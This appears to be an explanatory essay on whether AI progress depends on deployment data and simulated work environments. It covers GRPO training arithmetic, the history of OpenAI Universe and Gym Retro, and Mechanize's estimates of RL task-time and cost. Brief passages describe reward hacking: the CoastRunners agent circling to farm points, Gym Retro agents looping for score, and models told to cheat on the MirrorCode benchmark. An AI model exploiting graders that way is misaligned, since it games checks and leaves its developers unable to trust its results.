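# Deployment data, on-the-job learning and work simulations as the path to general AI

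## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn in stages. First, in pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a test or a judging model scores the attempts, and the training software changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to favour what scored well. Pretraining uses what people have already written, but somebody has to supply the tasks that a model practises on in RL.

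One view of AI progress holds that broad competence will come from practice on realistic work, so an AI company depends on the rest of the economy for its next improvements. OpenAI acted on an early form of this idea in 2016 with Universe, a platform where a program could practise using many games, websites and applications. The claim now has three parts. Models get good mainly at what they practise. For most jobs, practice material does not yet exist in a form a company can train on. Someone must therefore produce it, either by building simulations of the work or by putting models into real jobs and recording what happens there.

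People who accept the first two parts disagree about the third. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that simulation can supply the material and expects it to come from real use. Mechanize, a start-up, builds simulated workplaces and wants them to capture the full scope of what people do at their jobs. Either way, progress would be deployment-bound, meaning it could not get far ahead of the use of models in real work.

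The rival view puts AI research first. A lab builds models that can do AI research, those models build better ones, and progress accelerates inside the lab without much more hardware. This is called a software intelligence explosion. The resulting system would learn accounting, law and factory management afterwards. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought expects such a system to need no more examples of a job than a human trainee does. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows the same order in its forecasts, with full automation of coding as an early milestone and superhuman ability at nearly all cognitive tasks as a later one.

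Labs have already made some progress towards automating AI research. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026), which put the probability of a strict version of the milestone, requiring an autonomous system, at only 43%. IFP, a think tank, concluded in August 2026 that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research has empirical support, but that researchers understand much less well how far such automation would speed up AI in general. The two pictures differ on the size of that effect. Two of Mechanize's founders had already argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that broad automation would come first. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job. The rest called for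 equipment, coordination or a physical presence, and they thought a system that could manage all that could probably do most ordinary jobs already.

### One task, eight attempts

A small office job helps explain the terms in this dispute. Suppose a company wants a model to reconcile a supplier's invoices, which means checking that the bills agree with the contract, the receipts and the payments. *Skill2Env* (2026) includes an example of almost exactly this task. The model receives a folder of documents and is asked to check one quarter's billing line by line against the agreement, compare travel claims with receipts, verify the arithmetic and the VAT, and match the total against the payments ledger. The folder also holds papers from an earlier year, which are out of scope but could be included by mistake.

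The environment is the software the model works in. It includes the folder, the spreadsheet program and the ledger, as well as the actions the model can take (opening a file, searching, changing a cell) and what each action changes. A task is one assignment in that environment, made up of an instruction and a grader, which is the test, rule or judging model that scores the result. Here the grader could compare the model's list of billing errors with a list the task's author prepared beforehand. A rollout is one complete attempt, from opening the first file to finishing the list.

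*Echoverse TechReport 2* (2026), a Microsoft report on training models to use applications, gives three practical objections to letting a model practise in a real company's accounting system. Every attempt writes to a real account, nobody can reset the system between tries, and the true state of the data is hidden behind the screen. The Microsoft team therefore rebuilds each application around its own database, which the team can break, reset and inspect.

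Suppose the model makes eight rollouts from the same starting files. They will differ because the model samples each word and action from a range of likely ones. Two rollouts might find every billing error and pass, while six miss a payment that the company made twice. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the rollouts' results with one another to produce a learning signal. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, with 16 rollouts per question.

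The calculation is short. Give each pass a score of 1 and each failure a score of 0. The group's average is 2/8, or 0.25, and its standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each rollout's weight, which researchers call its advantage, is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation:

- for a pass, (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ +1.73
- for a failure, (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.58

The training software then makes every word and action in the two passing rollouts somewhat more likely, in proportion to 1.73, and every word and action in the six failing ones somewhat less likely, in proportion to 0.58. If the model sorted the ledger by amount before comparing it with the invoices in the passing rollouts, it will do that more often, without anyone having to write down that sorting helps.

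*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general weights as √(failures/passes) for each pass and −√(passes/failures) for each failure. For a group of eight, the weights are as follows.

| Passes out of 8 | Weight of each pass | Weight of each failure | Total weight of the passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
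| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

The top and bottom rows matter most for the larger argument. If all eight rollouts fail or all eight pass, every score equals the average, so every weight is zero and no attempt is favoured. The model's parameters may still move a little because, as *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out, the method usually includes a second term, unrelated to the invoices, that holds the model close to an earlier version of itself. The total signal is largest when half the attempts pass, as *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) also points out.

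So a task is useful only while it is neither too hard nor too easy for the model. *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group of rollouts is uninformative, because all fail or all pass, as (1 − p)ⁿ + pⁿ, where p is the model's pass rate and n the number of rollouts. With eight rollouts, about 10% of groups are uninformative at a pass rate of 25%, and 78% at a pass rate of 3%. Labs can reduce this waste by running more rollouts. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for Epoch AI, report that buyers want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and may drop a task once the model passes about 70% of the time.

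Even so, models often fail every attempt at a task. On the hard mathematics problems in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 tries. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared training runs at several points and found that models did worse when they failed every attempt on a larger share of problems (a correlation of −0.86). Weaker models also fail more problems outright, so the correlation doesn't show which causes which. Some developers discard the useless groups, in which all attempts succeeded or all failed. *CRMWeaver* (2025) does this when training an agent for business software.

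This is also why RL does not replace pretraining. A model that knew nothing about invoices would fail all eight attempts, and would still fail every time if it made eight hundred. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), written for Mechanize, proposes a three-step sequence for any occupation. The model first trains on records of professionals doing the work, so that some of its attempts succeed. It then trains with RL in simulated workplaces, and finally learns from its successes and failures in real use.

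The signal is crude as well as fragile. Luo and colleagues note that every word in a rollout gets the same weight, so if an attempt handles the VAT perfectly but misses the double payment, the model becomes less likely to repeat any of its steps, including the correct ones. Penalizing a failure also doesn't show the model what it should have done. Their method has the model learn from failed attempts by comparing them with a successful one.

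A grader can also reward luck. Suppose it checked only a yes-or-no answer to whether the supplier overcharged. A model that works out the answer one time in ten and otherwise flips a coin will pass 55% of the time, and fewer than a fifth of its passes will come from reasoning. Wang and colleagues found this problem in multiple-choice questions and in agents that search for answers, since GRPO gives a lucky pass the same weight as one reached by reasoning. Reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting the grader without doing the intended task, is a worse problem. A usable practice task therefore needs a careful grader as much as a realistic ledger, and for many jobs the grader is harder to build.

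### How far practice reaches

How much practice this would take depends partly on sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves from a given amount of experience. A new clerk who overlooks a double payment and is told about it by the boss will probably check for them from then on. The model improved only slightly from eight full attempts, and would need many more groups like that one. Forethought estimates that today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person takes in over a lifetime. Both camps know about this gap. Davidson's case depends on automated researchers closing it, whereas Reed replies that even a very efficient learner can learn nothing from data that does not exist.

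Transfer is improvement on tasks that the model did not train on. If practice on invoices also made a model better at payroll, tax returns and customer complaints, a company could simulate a few jobs and skip the rest. The first part of the claim is, in effect, that this mostly does not happen. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, write that skills from narrow RL deteriorate quickly outside the situations in which the model practised. They propose training models across thousands of different environments. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could learn new text tasks from a few examples because its pretraining was so broad, and they expect similarly broad RL to have a similar effect. Their company, Mechanize, makes RL environments, so both the problem they describe and the solution they propose favour its business.

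Some evidence points the other way. In an experiment in *AgentJet* (2026), RL on about 1,000 invented financial research questions also improved a model's research reports on other subjects. All of the tasks were still research, though, and research on a new subject is closer to financial research than running a warehouse is. One environment founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks, which are cheap to make, carry over to other abilities less well than other kinds of tasks do. None of this evidence measures transfer across whole occupations or shows whether training on a much wider variety of tasks would produce it.

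### Why coding came first

Mathematics and coding were the first fields where labs used RL at scale, and office work has followed. Mathematics was easy because many problems have a checkable answer and need almost no environment. Coding had a different advantage, which largely explains the second part of the claim.

A public code repository contains the programmer's work itself, including every version of the program, the changes people made, the bug reports that prompted them and the tests the finished version had to pass. To make a task, a developer can take the version from just before someone fixed a bug, instruct the model to fix it, and run the tests. The repository therefore supplies the environment, the instruction and the grader. Pretraining on such repositories has also already shown the model what good code looks like.

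Work on invoices leaves no such public record. The web has textbooks on reconciliation, blank templates and advice from accountants, and a model trained on them can explain the procedure very well. But the ledgers are in private systems, the e-mail in which a supplier admitted the mistake is in someone's inbox, and a clerk's reason for letting a small difference pass may never have been written down. As Reed puts it, there is "no Github for closing a Series B" (Github is the largest host of public code, and a Series B is a round of investment in a young company). Reed compares training on descriptions of such work to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

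The contrast is a matter of degree, since even software engineering has large parts without a ready-made grader. Erdil and colleagues point out that a repository's tests cannot show whether a programmer understood a customer's vague request, or whether the code will be easy to maintain in five years. They compare today's shortage of training material to trying to train GPT-4 on all the text that existed in 1980. They argue that the material for most jobs is missing for now, and that money and effort can produce it.

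The money and effort this path requires depend on questions that the invoice example leaves open. Nobody knows how many thousands of years of human work a model would have to practise before its skills spread by themselves to new jobs, or how closely a simulated ledger must resemble a real one before success with it predicts success with real ledgers. If accountants must write each practice task, tasks will stay scarce and their supply will grow slowly, which would give more bargaining power to the firms that own the real ledgers and the software companies whose products hold them. If models can write and grade their own tasks, a lab may need very little from outside, and those companies would lose bargaining power. The answers also affect safety. If a model can learn to run a finance department only through years of use in finance departments, regulators and the public will see the ability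 develop. If a lab can produce it in private, they may not see it until the system is finished.

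## 2015 to 2022: OpenAI Universe and the first general computer agents

OpenAI was a year-old non-profit laboratory when it tried to train a program by letting it practise on ordinary software. One of its early published technical goals was to solve a wide variety of games with a single agent, a program that chooses and takes actions. In April 2016 it released Gym, a toolkit for developing and comparing reinforcement learning methods. Universe followed on 5 December 2016 and extended the idea from games to, in principle, any computer program.

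Each RL agent of that period started with random weights, pressed buttons through tens of millions of trials, and learned to play one game and nothing else. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, quoted in Scientific American (2016), said that a network that had learned its way around a 3D maze was "completely lost" if someone changed the maze's colour.

OpenAI argued in its announcement, *Universe* (2016), that the remedy was to train AI systems on "the full range of tasks we expect them to solve". It wanted one agent that could use experience from many environments to master unfamiliar, difficult ones quickly, which it thought would be a major step towards general intelligence. It hoped Universe would set off the kind of competition that ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, had. The error rate on ImageNet dropped from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016 as researchers competed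 on it.

Some people at OpenAI already saw this as a contest over practice material. Jack Clark (2016) wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter *Import AI* that the new strategic battleground was "environments and computation, rather than static datasets". Facebook had released tools for training agents on the strategy game StarCraft, DeepMind had a partnership with the game's publisher, and Microsoft had turned Minecraft into a research platform. Apart from the emphasis on games, Clark's argument resembles the one environment companies make today.

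### An agent at a remote desktop

Universe ran each program inside a container, a sealed package holding everything the program needs. The agent connected to it through remote-desktop software, the kind people use to operate an office computer from home. It received a 1,024-by-768-pixel image of the screen and sent back keypresses and mouse movements, with no access to the program's code or memory. Any program, such as a racing game, a spreadsheet or a photo editor, could therefore become an environment without its maker rewriting it. Because people also use a screen, keyboard and mouse, OpenAI could compare agents with human players and record human demonstrations.

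The Universe release contained about a thousand environments. Most were Flash games, small games that ran in web browsers, and the rest included Atari games and 80 miniature browser tasks. Only a few hundred environments were ready for RL, and just 100 of the 1,000 Flash games had a score an agent could use.

In Atari games, researchers could read the score directly from the console's simulated memory. Flash games stored their scores in too many different ways for this, so OpenAI read the score off the screen. Ordinary text-recognition software struggled with decorative fonts and moving backgrounds, so the team built a neural network to read the digits. The agent received this score through a channel separate from the screen image.

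The game's own score served as the grader, which limited the choice of software considerably. An agent could open a spreadsheet through Universe, but a spreadsheet doesn't show a score for how well someone has filled it in. When OpenAI asked software makers for more programs, it asked for ones with an on-screen number or a well-defined objective. It also needed their permission, which it had obtained from companies including EA, Valve and Microsoft Studios. So even in 2016, training agents on existing software meant depending on other firms, though OpenAI wanted only their products, not records of how their staff worked.

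OpenAI published a starter agent with the platform. It used A3C, an older RL method than GRPO. In A3C, the network estimates at each moment the score it will get from then on, and training makes an action more likely when the result is better than that estimate. GRPO instead compares several attempts at the same task. Several copies of the A3C agent play at once and pool their updates.

The agent's best-known result was in the table-tennis game Pong, which it played at four times normal speed. After about an hour of training it scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people playing at the same speed scored −11. In the racing game Neon Race, according to the code notes in OpenAI's *universe starter agent* (2016), 16 copies reached 80% of the maximum score in one to two hours and the full score in about 12. OpenAI warned in the same notes that it had tuned the program for Pong and could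 not guarantee its performance elsewhere. The results showed that the remote-desktop arrangement worked, but they were not evidence of a general agent, because each game needed its own training run.

### World of Bits

The browser tasks in Universe came closest to office work. They belonged to World of Bits, a project led by Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) describes a platform where agents complete tasks on the internet with low-level keyboard and mouse actions.

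Web tasks raise two problems that games do not. Someone has to invent a large, varied set of them, each with a clear test of success, and websites change from day to day, which makes experiments hard to repeat. Shi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write tasks as questions in ordinary language and to demonstrate on real websites how to find the answers. The researchers saved the web traffic from those sessions and used it to build an offline copy of each site. OpenAI also used such recordings for a flight-booking task, partly to avoid booking many real flights. Microsoft rebuilt business applications in 2026 for much the same reasons.

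The researchers also used the demonstrations before any RL, training the agent to copy what the human had done on each screen, a method called behavioural cloning. Agents trained with cloning and RL could complete a range of the web tasks. OpenAI had also found imitation useful on its miniature browser tasks, which ranged from clicking a named button to replying to a contact in a simulated e-mail program. RL alone failed on some of them because the agent never succeeded by chance, but agents trained to imitate human recordings solved them.

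*Learning to Navigate the Web* (2019) describes an agent that reached a 100% success rate on several difficult World of Bits tasks without demonstrations. The researchers broke the work into smaller, synthetic instructions and trained the agent on those before the full ones. It could handle forms with up to 100 elements and 14 million possible instructions. The result showed that RL from scratch could learn some web tasks, but the tasks were miniature, and the researchers who designed the intermediate steps supplied much of the guidance that demonstrations would have given.

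### Why practice from scratch stalled

Suppose that an agent without demonstrations has to take six correct actions in a row to reply to an e-mail, that it has 20 plausible actions to choose from at each step, and that any mistake ruins the attempt. If it acts at random, it picks correctly 5% of the time and gets all six right on average once in 20⁶ (64 million) attempts. The table gives the same calculation for agents with some idea of what to do, assuming 30 seconds for each attempt.

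| Chance of the right action at each step | Chance of completing all six | Average attempts per success | Time in one environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 64 million | 64 million | 61 years |
| 50% | 1.6% | 64 | 32 minutes |
| 80% | 26% | about 4 | about 2 minutes |

Real tasks are messier than this. A user can often undo a wrong click, which makes them easier, but an agent that has to steer a mouse across nearly 800,000 pixels has far more than 20 choices. The steepness of the curve matters more than these details. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) gave booking flights and replying to e-mails as examples of tasks where one error can spoil the whole sequence of actions. They observed that learning stagnates when an agent cannot discover a successful sequence, so they used demonstrations to guide which actions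 the agent tried.

Under A3C, as under GRPO, an agent that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. The network's estimate of its future score settles near zero and every result is also zero, so no action does better than the estimate.

Universe's programs ran in real time, which made this worse. They kept running whether or not the agent acted, so it could not take "thinking breaks", according to the notes in OpenAI's *universe* code repository. Researchers also could not speed the programs up to collect experience faster, as they could with a simulated Atari. With the ordinary Atari version of Pong, 32 copies of the starter agent learned the game in ten minutes. The remote-desktop version took up to two hours, though the hardware may have differed. Even running 32 environments in parallel, as OpenAI did with the online game slither.io, would only cut the table's 61 years for one short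 e-mail task to just under two.

Delay also made learning harder. Over the public internet, an image took about 110 milliseconds to reach the agent, the agent took 10 to choose an action, and the action took another 30 to have an effect. The total is shorter than human reaction time, but people allow for lag, whereas the agent had to work out from the score alone which of its recent keypresses had mattered. The starter agent learned Pong when it ran in the same cloud as the game, but had difficulty when it ran elsewhere.

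Finally, the agent started with no knowledge of language or websites. Someone who has never used a particular airline's website still knows to enter a date in the box marked "Depart" and to click "Search" last. Those words were only pixels to an agent with random weights. It would have had to learn to read English and what buttons are for from a score that arrived only after it had used both skills correctly.

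Later in December 2016, OpenAI published *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), about a Universe experiment that had gone wrong. The agent was playing CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting green blocks along the course. According to DeepMind (2020), the agent went in circles, kept hitting the same blocks and never finished the race. This early, clear example of reward hacking happened because OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, while the game's designers had intended it for human players, who already wanted to win.

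### The replacement, and what it revealed

OpenAI dropped Universe in April 2018, citing engineering problems. It wrote in *Retro Contest* (2018) that it had not been able to get good results because the environments ran out of sync with the agent, could run only in real time, and were often unreliable because the software had to work out the state of a game from the screen. According to a catalogue entry for the repository, the starter agent's code was last changed on 7 April, two days after that announcement.

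With its replacement, Gym Retro, OpenAI dropped ordinary software and went back to old console games. Gym Retro ran them in emulators, programs that imitate the console, and read the score from the game's memory. By May 2018 it had over 1,000 games. It is a fair test of OpenAI's explanation because, if engineering had been the main obstacle, agents should have done much better once the engineering problems were removed.

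In *Gym Retro* (2018), OpenAI reported that existing methods did very well on games with frequent rewards where the difficulty lay in fast reactions. In the shooting game Gradius, for example, each enemy hit earns points, so an agent starts learning at once. Agents still failed at games with rare rewards or ones that required planning more than a few seconds ahead, so the exploration problem remained even without the earlier engineering faults. OpenAI expected that the full collection would need techniques nobody had developed yet. Agents also continued to exploit scores, and in two games they got stuck in endless loops that earned points.

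OpenAI also used Gym Retro to measure transfer, which it had promised to do for Universe within weeks of the launch. In the Retro Contest, entrants could train their programs on a set of levels from the Sonic the Hedgehog games, and OpenAI then tested the programs on new levels it had built. PPO, a standard RL method, nearly doubled its score when it was first trained on the training levels. People still did far better after two hours on the training levels and one hour on each test level, although the programs had about 18 hours of play per test level. The best entry scored 4,692 out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000, according to OpenAI's results for the *Retro Contest* (2018). OpenAI's *Gym Retro* repository has been read-only since 29 May 2026.

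### What pretraining changed

Karpathy assessed Universe in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He called the field's years of RL on games "a bit of a misstep", one that the early OpenAI shared. He said he had always doubted that games would lead to general intelligence, and had wanted something like an accountant that works in the real digital world. But he was equally critical of his own web project, which he described as "way too early". An agent that presses keys and clicks at random would use a huge amount of computing and get too few rewards to learn, he argued. It lacked the representational power that a neural network acquires in pretraining. In his account, computer-using agents became practical once researchers built them on top of language models.

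Karpathy was there, but his account is hindsight, and it differs from what OpenAI wrote in 2018. The Gym Retro results favour his account, since better engineering alone did not fix the games with rare rewards. A more direct comparison from 2022 also favours it, when OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft using a method it called Video PreTraining.

Many videos online show people playing Minecraft, but they do not record which keys the players pressed. OpenAI paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours, recorded their keys and mouse, and trained a small model on those recordings to infer the actions from the pictures. It then used that model to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a larger model on the labeled video to predict the player's next action from what was on the screen. Finally, it applied RL, with rewards for each step toward making a diamond pickaxe, which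 takes a skilled person more than 20 minutes.

The pretrained agent learned to make the pickaxe, succeeding in 2.5% of its ten-minute games. A model with random weights, trained with the same RL, earned almost no reward and never learned to gather logs. Both agents had the same game, rewards and keyboard-and-mouse interface, so the difference came from what the first had learned by watching. OpenAI called the work "a step towards general computer-using agents".

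In terms of the earlier table, pretraining moves an agent from the top row to a lower one. An agent that picks the right action half the time succeeds once in 64 attempts, which is often enough for RL to learn from. Issa Fulford, who worked on a later computer-using agent at OpenAI, told an interviewer that the model must be able to complete tasks at a basic level before RL begins, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest agent brings its long-standing 2017 vision for advanced AI capabilities*. The team's code name for the computer-use part was "World of Bits 2".

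DeepMind's Gato, also from 2022, was a single network that learned about 600 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It learned by imitating recorded examples, without doing any RL itself. This let it cover many tasks, but it needed recordings of each one already being done well.

Later models have surpassed all of these scores. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *The work now within reach* calls the model state of the art in computer use and browsing. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model brings agents closer to doing complex professional work on their own.

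### The experiment nobody ran

Universe was meant to test whether practice on hundreds of different programs would make an agent quick to learn the next one. Its agents had trouble learning many of the programs at all, so that question went unanswered. The failure is good evidence that a large collection of environments is not enough for an agent with no prior knowledge, at least with the methods and computers of 2016, but it is very weak evidence about an agent already trained on much of the text on the internet.

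Some researchers instead blamed a lack of variety in the training tasks. DeepMind (2021) argued that RL agents had failed to adapt to new tasks because nobody could train them on enough different ones, and built XLand, a simulated 3D world whose software could generate billions of tasks. Universe had only a few hundred scored environments. But XLand's tasks were games such as finding objects and navigating, in worlds that all worked the same way, and an accountant's tasks vary in ways that are much harder to generate.

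The Minecraft result supports the view that practice works after pretraining, but it also shows that the difficulty is now in getting data to pretrain on. OpenAI could pretrain its agent because players had posted tens of thousands of hours of gameplay video online, and a modest amount of paid recording was enough to make that footage usable. Few people post videos of office work such as reconciling invoices. For most jobs, a company would have to rely on the general knowledge a model had learned from text, or pay for far more recording.

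Pretraining also makes the original question harder to answer. If a modern model is trained on 500 kinds of office work and then does well at another, it may have learned to handle unfamiliar jobs, or its pretraining data may have covered that job well enough. To tell these apart, a lab would have to train copies of the same pretrained model on narrow and broad sets of tasks, giving each the same total amount of training, and compare them on tasks outside both sets. The Retro Contest came closest to this with its Sonic levels. The gain was large, but it came from transfer between levels of the same game, and OpenAI regarded transfer between different games as the harder problem.

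## 2025: estimates of how much practice broad competence needs

OpenAI never found out how many programs an agent would have to practise on before it could learn new ones quickly. In June 2025, Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize addressed a similar question. They estimated that if labs used as much computation for RL as they then used for pretraining their best models, the models would complete roughly 10,000 years of task-time, which is the time a human would need to do the same tasks. The estimate is easy to check because it rests on a single training run and a few lines of arithmetic.

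### From six years to six thousand

Barnett and colleagues assumed that DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 maths problems and that a person would need five minutes for each. That comes to 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years of continuous work, which they rounded to six.

They then compared the computation used for R1's RL, about 6 × 10²³ operations (single arithmetic steps on a chip), with that used to pretrain a leading model, about 6 × 10²⁶, or a thousand times as many. If task-time grows in proportion to computation, scaling RL up a thousandfold would require about 6,000 years of practice. They were unsure of the details and gave 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude.

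These are years of round-the-clock work. A calendar year has about 8,800 hours and a working year about 2,000, so 6,000 years of task-time is about 26,000 working years. Barnett and colleagues compared their total with the effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V, which they put at about 10,000 years each. Estimates of that kind normally count working years, in which case 10,000 years of task-time would equal more than four such projects.

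The bigger problem is that the arithmetic shows how much practice a certain computing budget can use up, but not how much a model needs to become broadly competent. The link to competence is an analogy with GPT-3. People would have needed tens of thousands of years to write the 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) that GPT-3 trained on, and Barnett and colleagues expect RL on a comparable scale to bring comparable flexibility. Nobody has shown that a year's worth of practice tasks teaches a model as broadly as a year's worth of writing.

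### Checking the inputs

The figure of 6 × 10²³ operations matches one in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, which Ege Erdil wrote before he co-founded Mechanize. He multiplied 8,000 training steps by 1,024 questions per step, 64 attempts per question, 4,000 tokens per attempt and the number of operations the model performs per token. DeepSeek had not yet disclosed the number of questions or attempts, so Erdil took both from its earlier work and called them the biggest source of uncertainty in his calculation.

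DeepSeek later explained in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) that the 600,000 items were sampled solutions, not RL problems. They came from a model that had already been through RL, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones as examples for the next model to imitate. The reasoning RL used about 80,000 problems, 26,000 of them in mathematics and the rest in code, science and logic. At five minutes each, that is about nine months of task-time instead of six years.

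The RL run probably also used less computation than Erdil estimated. DeepSeek reports that it took 101,000 chip-hours. At the chip speed he assumed, that allows at most 5.5 × 10²³ operations, which is below his estimate. At the 23% utilisation he calculated for DeepSeek's pretraining, the total would be about 1.3 × 10²³.

Fewer problems mean less initial task-time, but a smaller run means the scale-up to 6 × 10²⁶ is about 4,600-fold instead of a thousandfold. With both corrections, the estimate is about 3,500 years. The five minutes per problem is also a guess, and it looks low for Olympiad questions and programming contests. At 15 minutes, the estimate would be a little over 10,000 years. The order of magnitude therefore stays the same, but only because the errors happened to offset each other.

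The estimate also depends on future training resembling R1's. Barnett and colleagues say they assume a similar number of attempts per task and passes through the task set, and that they have little data on either. They also implicitly assume that computation stays proportional to task-time, which requires a model to write about as much text per hour of human work as R1 did and do about as much arithmetic per token. The table varies these assumptions one at a time, with the budget fixed at 6 × 10²⁶ operations.

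| Assumption changed | Task-time needed, in round-the-clock years | In working years |
|---|---|---|
| None (the June 2025 estimate) | 6,000 | 26,000 |
| 128 attempts per task instead of 64 | 3,000 | 13,000 |
| 16 attempts per task | 24,000 | 105,000 |
| One pass through the tasks instead of about 14 | 80,000 | 350,000 |
| Four times as much text per hour of human work | 1,500 | 6,600 |
| Ten times as much arithmetic per token | 600 | 2,600 |

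The estimate depends most on how often tasks can be reused. By Erdil's figures, training drew 8.2 million questions, so each of the assumed 600,000 problems would have come up about 14 times. If a task becomes too familiar after one pass to teach much more, a lab would need about 14 times as many tasks.

The assumption about text is more plausible. R1 generated about 4,000 tokens for a five-minute problem, or 48,000 per hour of human work. If an office task that takes a person eight hours takes a model 500,000 tokens, the rate is similar, at about 62,000 per hour. But a much larger model does more arithmetic per token, so the same budget allows less practice.

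### Rebuilding existing software

Even the lowest figure in the table is far more practice than people could write tasks for by hand in a reasonable time, so Barnett and colleagues looked for existing work that developers could turn into tasks, just as pretraining had used the web. They proposed replication training, in which a model rebuilds existing software. Each task consists of a detailed specification and a working copy of the original program. The grader runs the original and the rebuilt program and checks whether they behave identically. Barnett and colleagues suggested starting with small command-line tools, such as programs that encrypt files, and moving on to websites, professional software and games.

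This avoids much of the grading problem, because the model's version can be checked against the original program, and one that only looks finished fails. It also makes long tasks possible. To reproduce 10,000 lines of encryption code, a model must follow instructions exactly, notice its own earlier mistakes and keep going through what would take a person weeks.

Barnett and colleagues concede that comprehensive tests still take substantial engineering effort to write, and that programmers rarely have to copy an existing program exactly, except when they move it to a new system or replace an old one. They also doubt that replication would lead to the automation of all work, because a model could become an excellent programmer this way without learning to manage people or plan outside software. They describe replication as a bridge to whatever method comes next.

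The idea has since become a benchmark called MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model must rebuild one of 25 programs without seeing the source code, but it can run the original, read the documentation and try example inputs. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the developers keep hidden. Epoch AI scores the result on a separate machine without the original, so the model cannot pass by secretly calling it. When the developers told models to cheat, none succeeded.

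According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Clark (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 solved one task in 14 hours for $251, while Epoch AI and METR estimated that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. Memorisation may explain some of these results, since the programs are mostly open-source and models have probably seen their code in pretraining. Epoch AI found that models solved some programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did, which suggests that memorisation was not the main cause but does not rule it out.

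MirrorCode shows that developers can build replication tasks that last for weeks and resist cheating. It was built to measure models rather than train them, so it gives no evidence on whether practising such tasks helps with anything else.

### What a task is worth

In August 2025 the same three founders published *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), which compares what a lab pays for a task with what it pays to train on it.

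They started with the length of an attempt. An attempt at a task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, took about 20,000 tokens. The harder tasks that Mechanize was seeing took about 100,000, and Epoch AI had found that lengths were growing fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 within a year. They priced tokens at $15 per million, the rate xAI charged for its Grok 4 model, because a lab that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell that output. The calculation then runs as follows:

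- one attempt: 500,000 tokens at $15 per million = $7.50
- one training run, with 64 attempts: $480
- five runs that reuse the task: $2,400

They argued that a lab spending $2,400 on computing for each task would waste most of its money if it paid only $100 for the task itself, because a model learns little from a poor task however long it trains on it. They predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task. They also expected labs to move from tasks generated in bulk by software or written by low-paid contractors to sets of tasks that specialists spend months building, which is the kind of work Mechanize sells.

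The argument that good tasks and computing are worth more together is sound, but it does not show how much to spend on each. A lab should keep spending on task quality until another dollar would do more good if spent on computing, and that point could come at $100 or at $5,000. Erdil and colleagues had no measurements of how much a better task improves a model.

Their two essays also assume different amounts of reuse. The $480 covers one group of 64 attempts per run. The June estimate implies about 14 groups per problem in a run, which would cost about $6,500 per task at the same prices. If labs run only one group per problem, the June estimate rises to the 80,000 years in the table.

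Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated a much lower cost in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) and the comments beneath it. He assumed 100 to 1,000 long attempts per task at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 per task. Mechanize's 320 attempts fall within his range, so the disagreement is over the cost per attempt. He thought that labs would train on many smaller tasks with less text, and that public prices could be three times a lab's own computing costs. He also expected labs to spend about ten times less on environments than on the computing used to train on them. Labs can order more chips from an established industry, but nobody had an established way to multiply the production of good tasks in a few months. He accepted that labs might pay Mechanize's prices for some very good environments, but not for typical ones.

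Six thousand years of round-the-clock practice is about 53 million hours, or 6.6 million eight-hour tasks. These would cost about $1.3 billion at $200 per task, or about $13 billion at $2,000.

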